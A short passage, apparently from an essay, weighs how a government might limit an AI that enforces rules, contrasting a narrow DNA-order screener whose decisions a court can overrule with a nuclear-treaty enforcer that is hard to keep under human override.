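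A government could reduce these dangers by limiting an AI to narrow decisions and keeping the right to overrule it. For example, it could let an AI stop suspicious orders for DNA and let a court release any stopped by mistake. That is fairly safe, because a wrongly delayed order does little harm. An AI that enforced a treaty between nuclear powers would be much harder to limit. If each power could overrule it, each would have its veto back, and if none could, they would all have to trust it with their survival.
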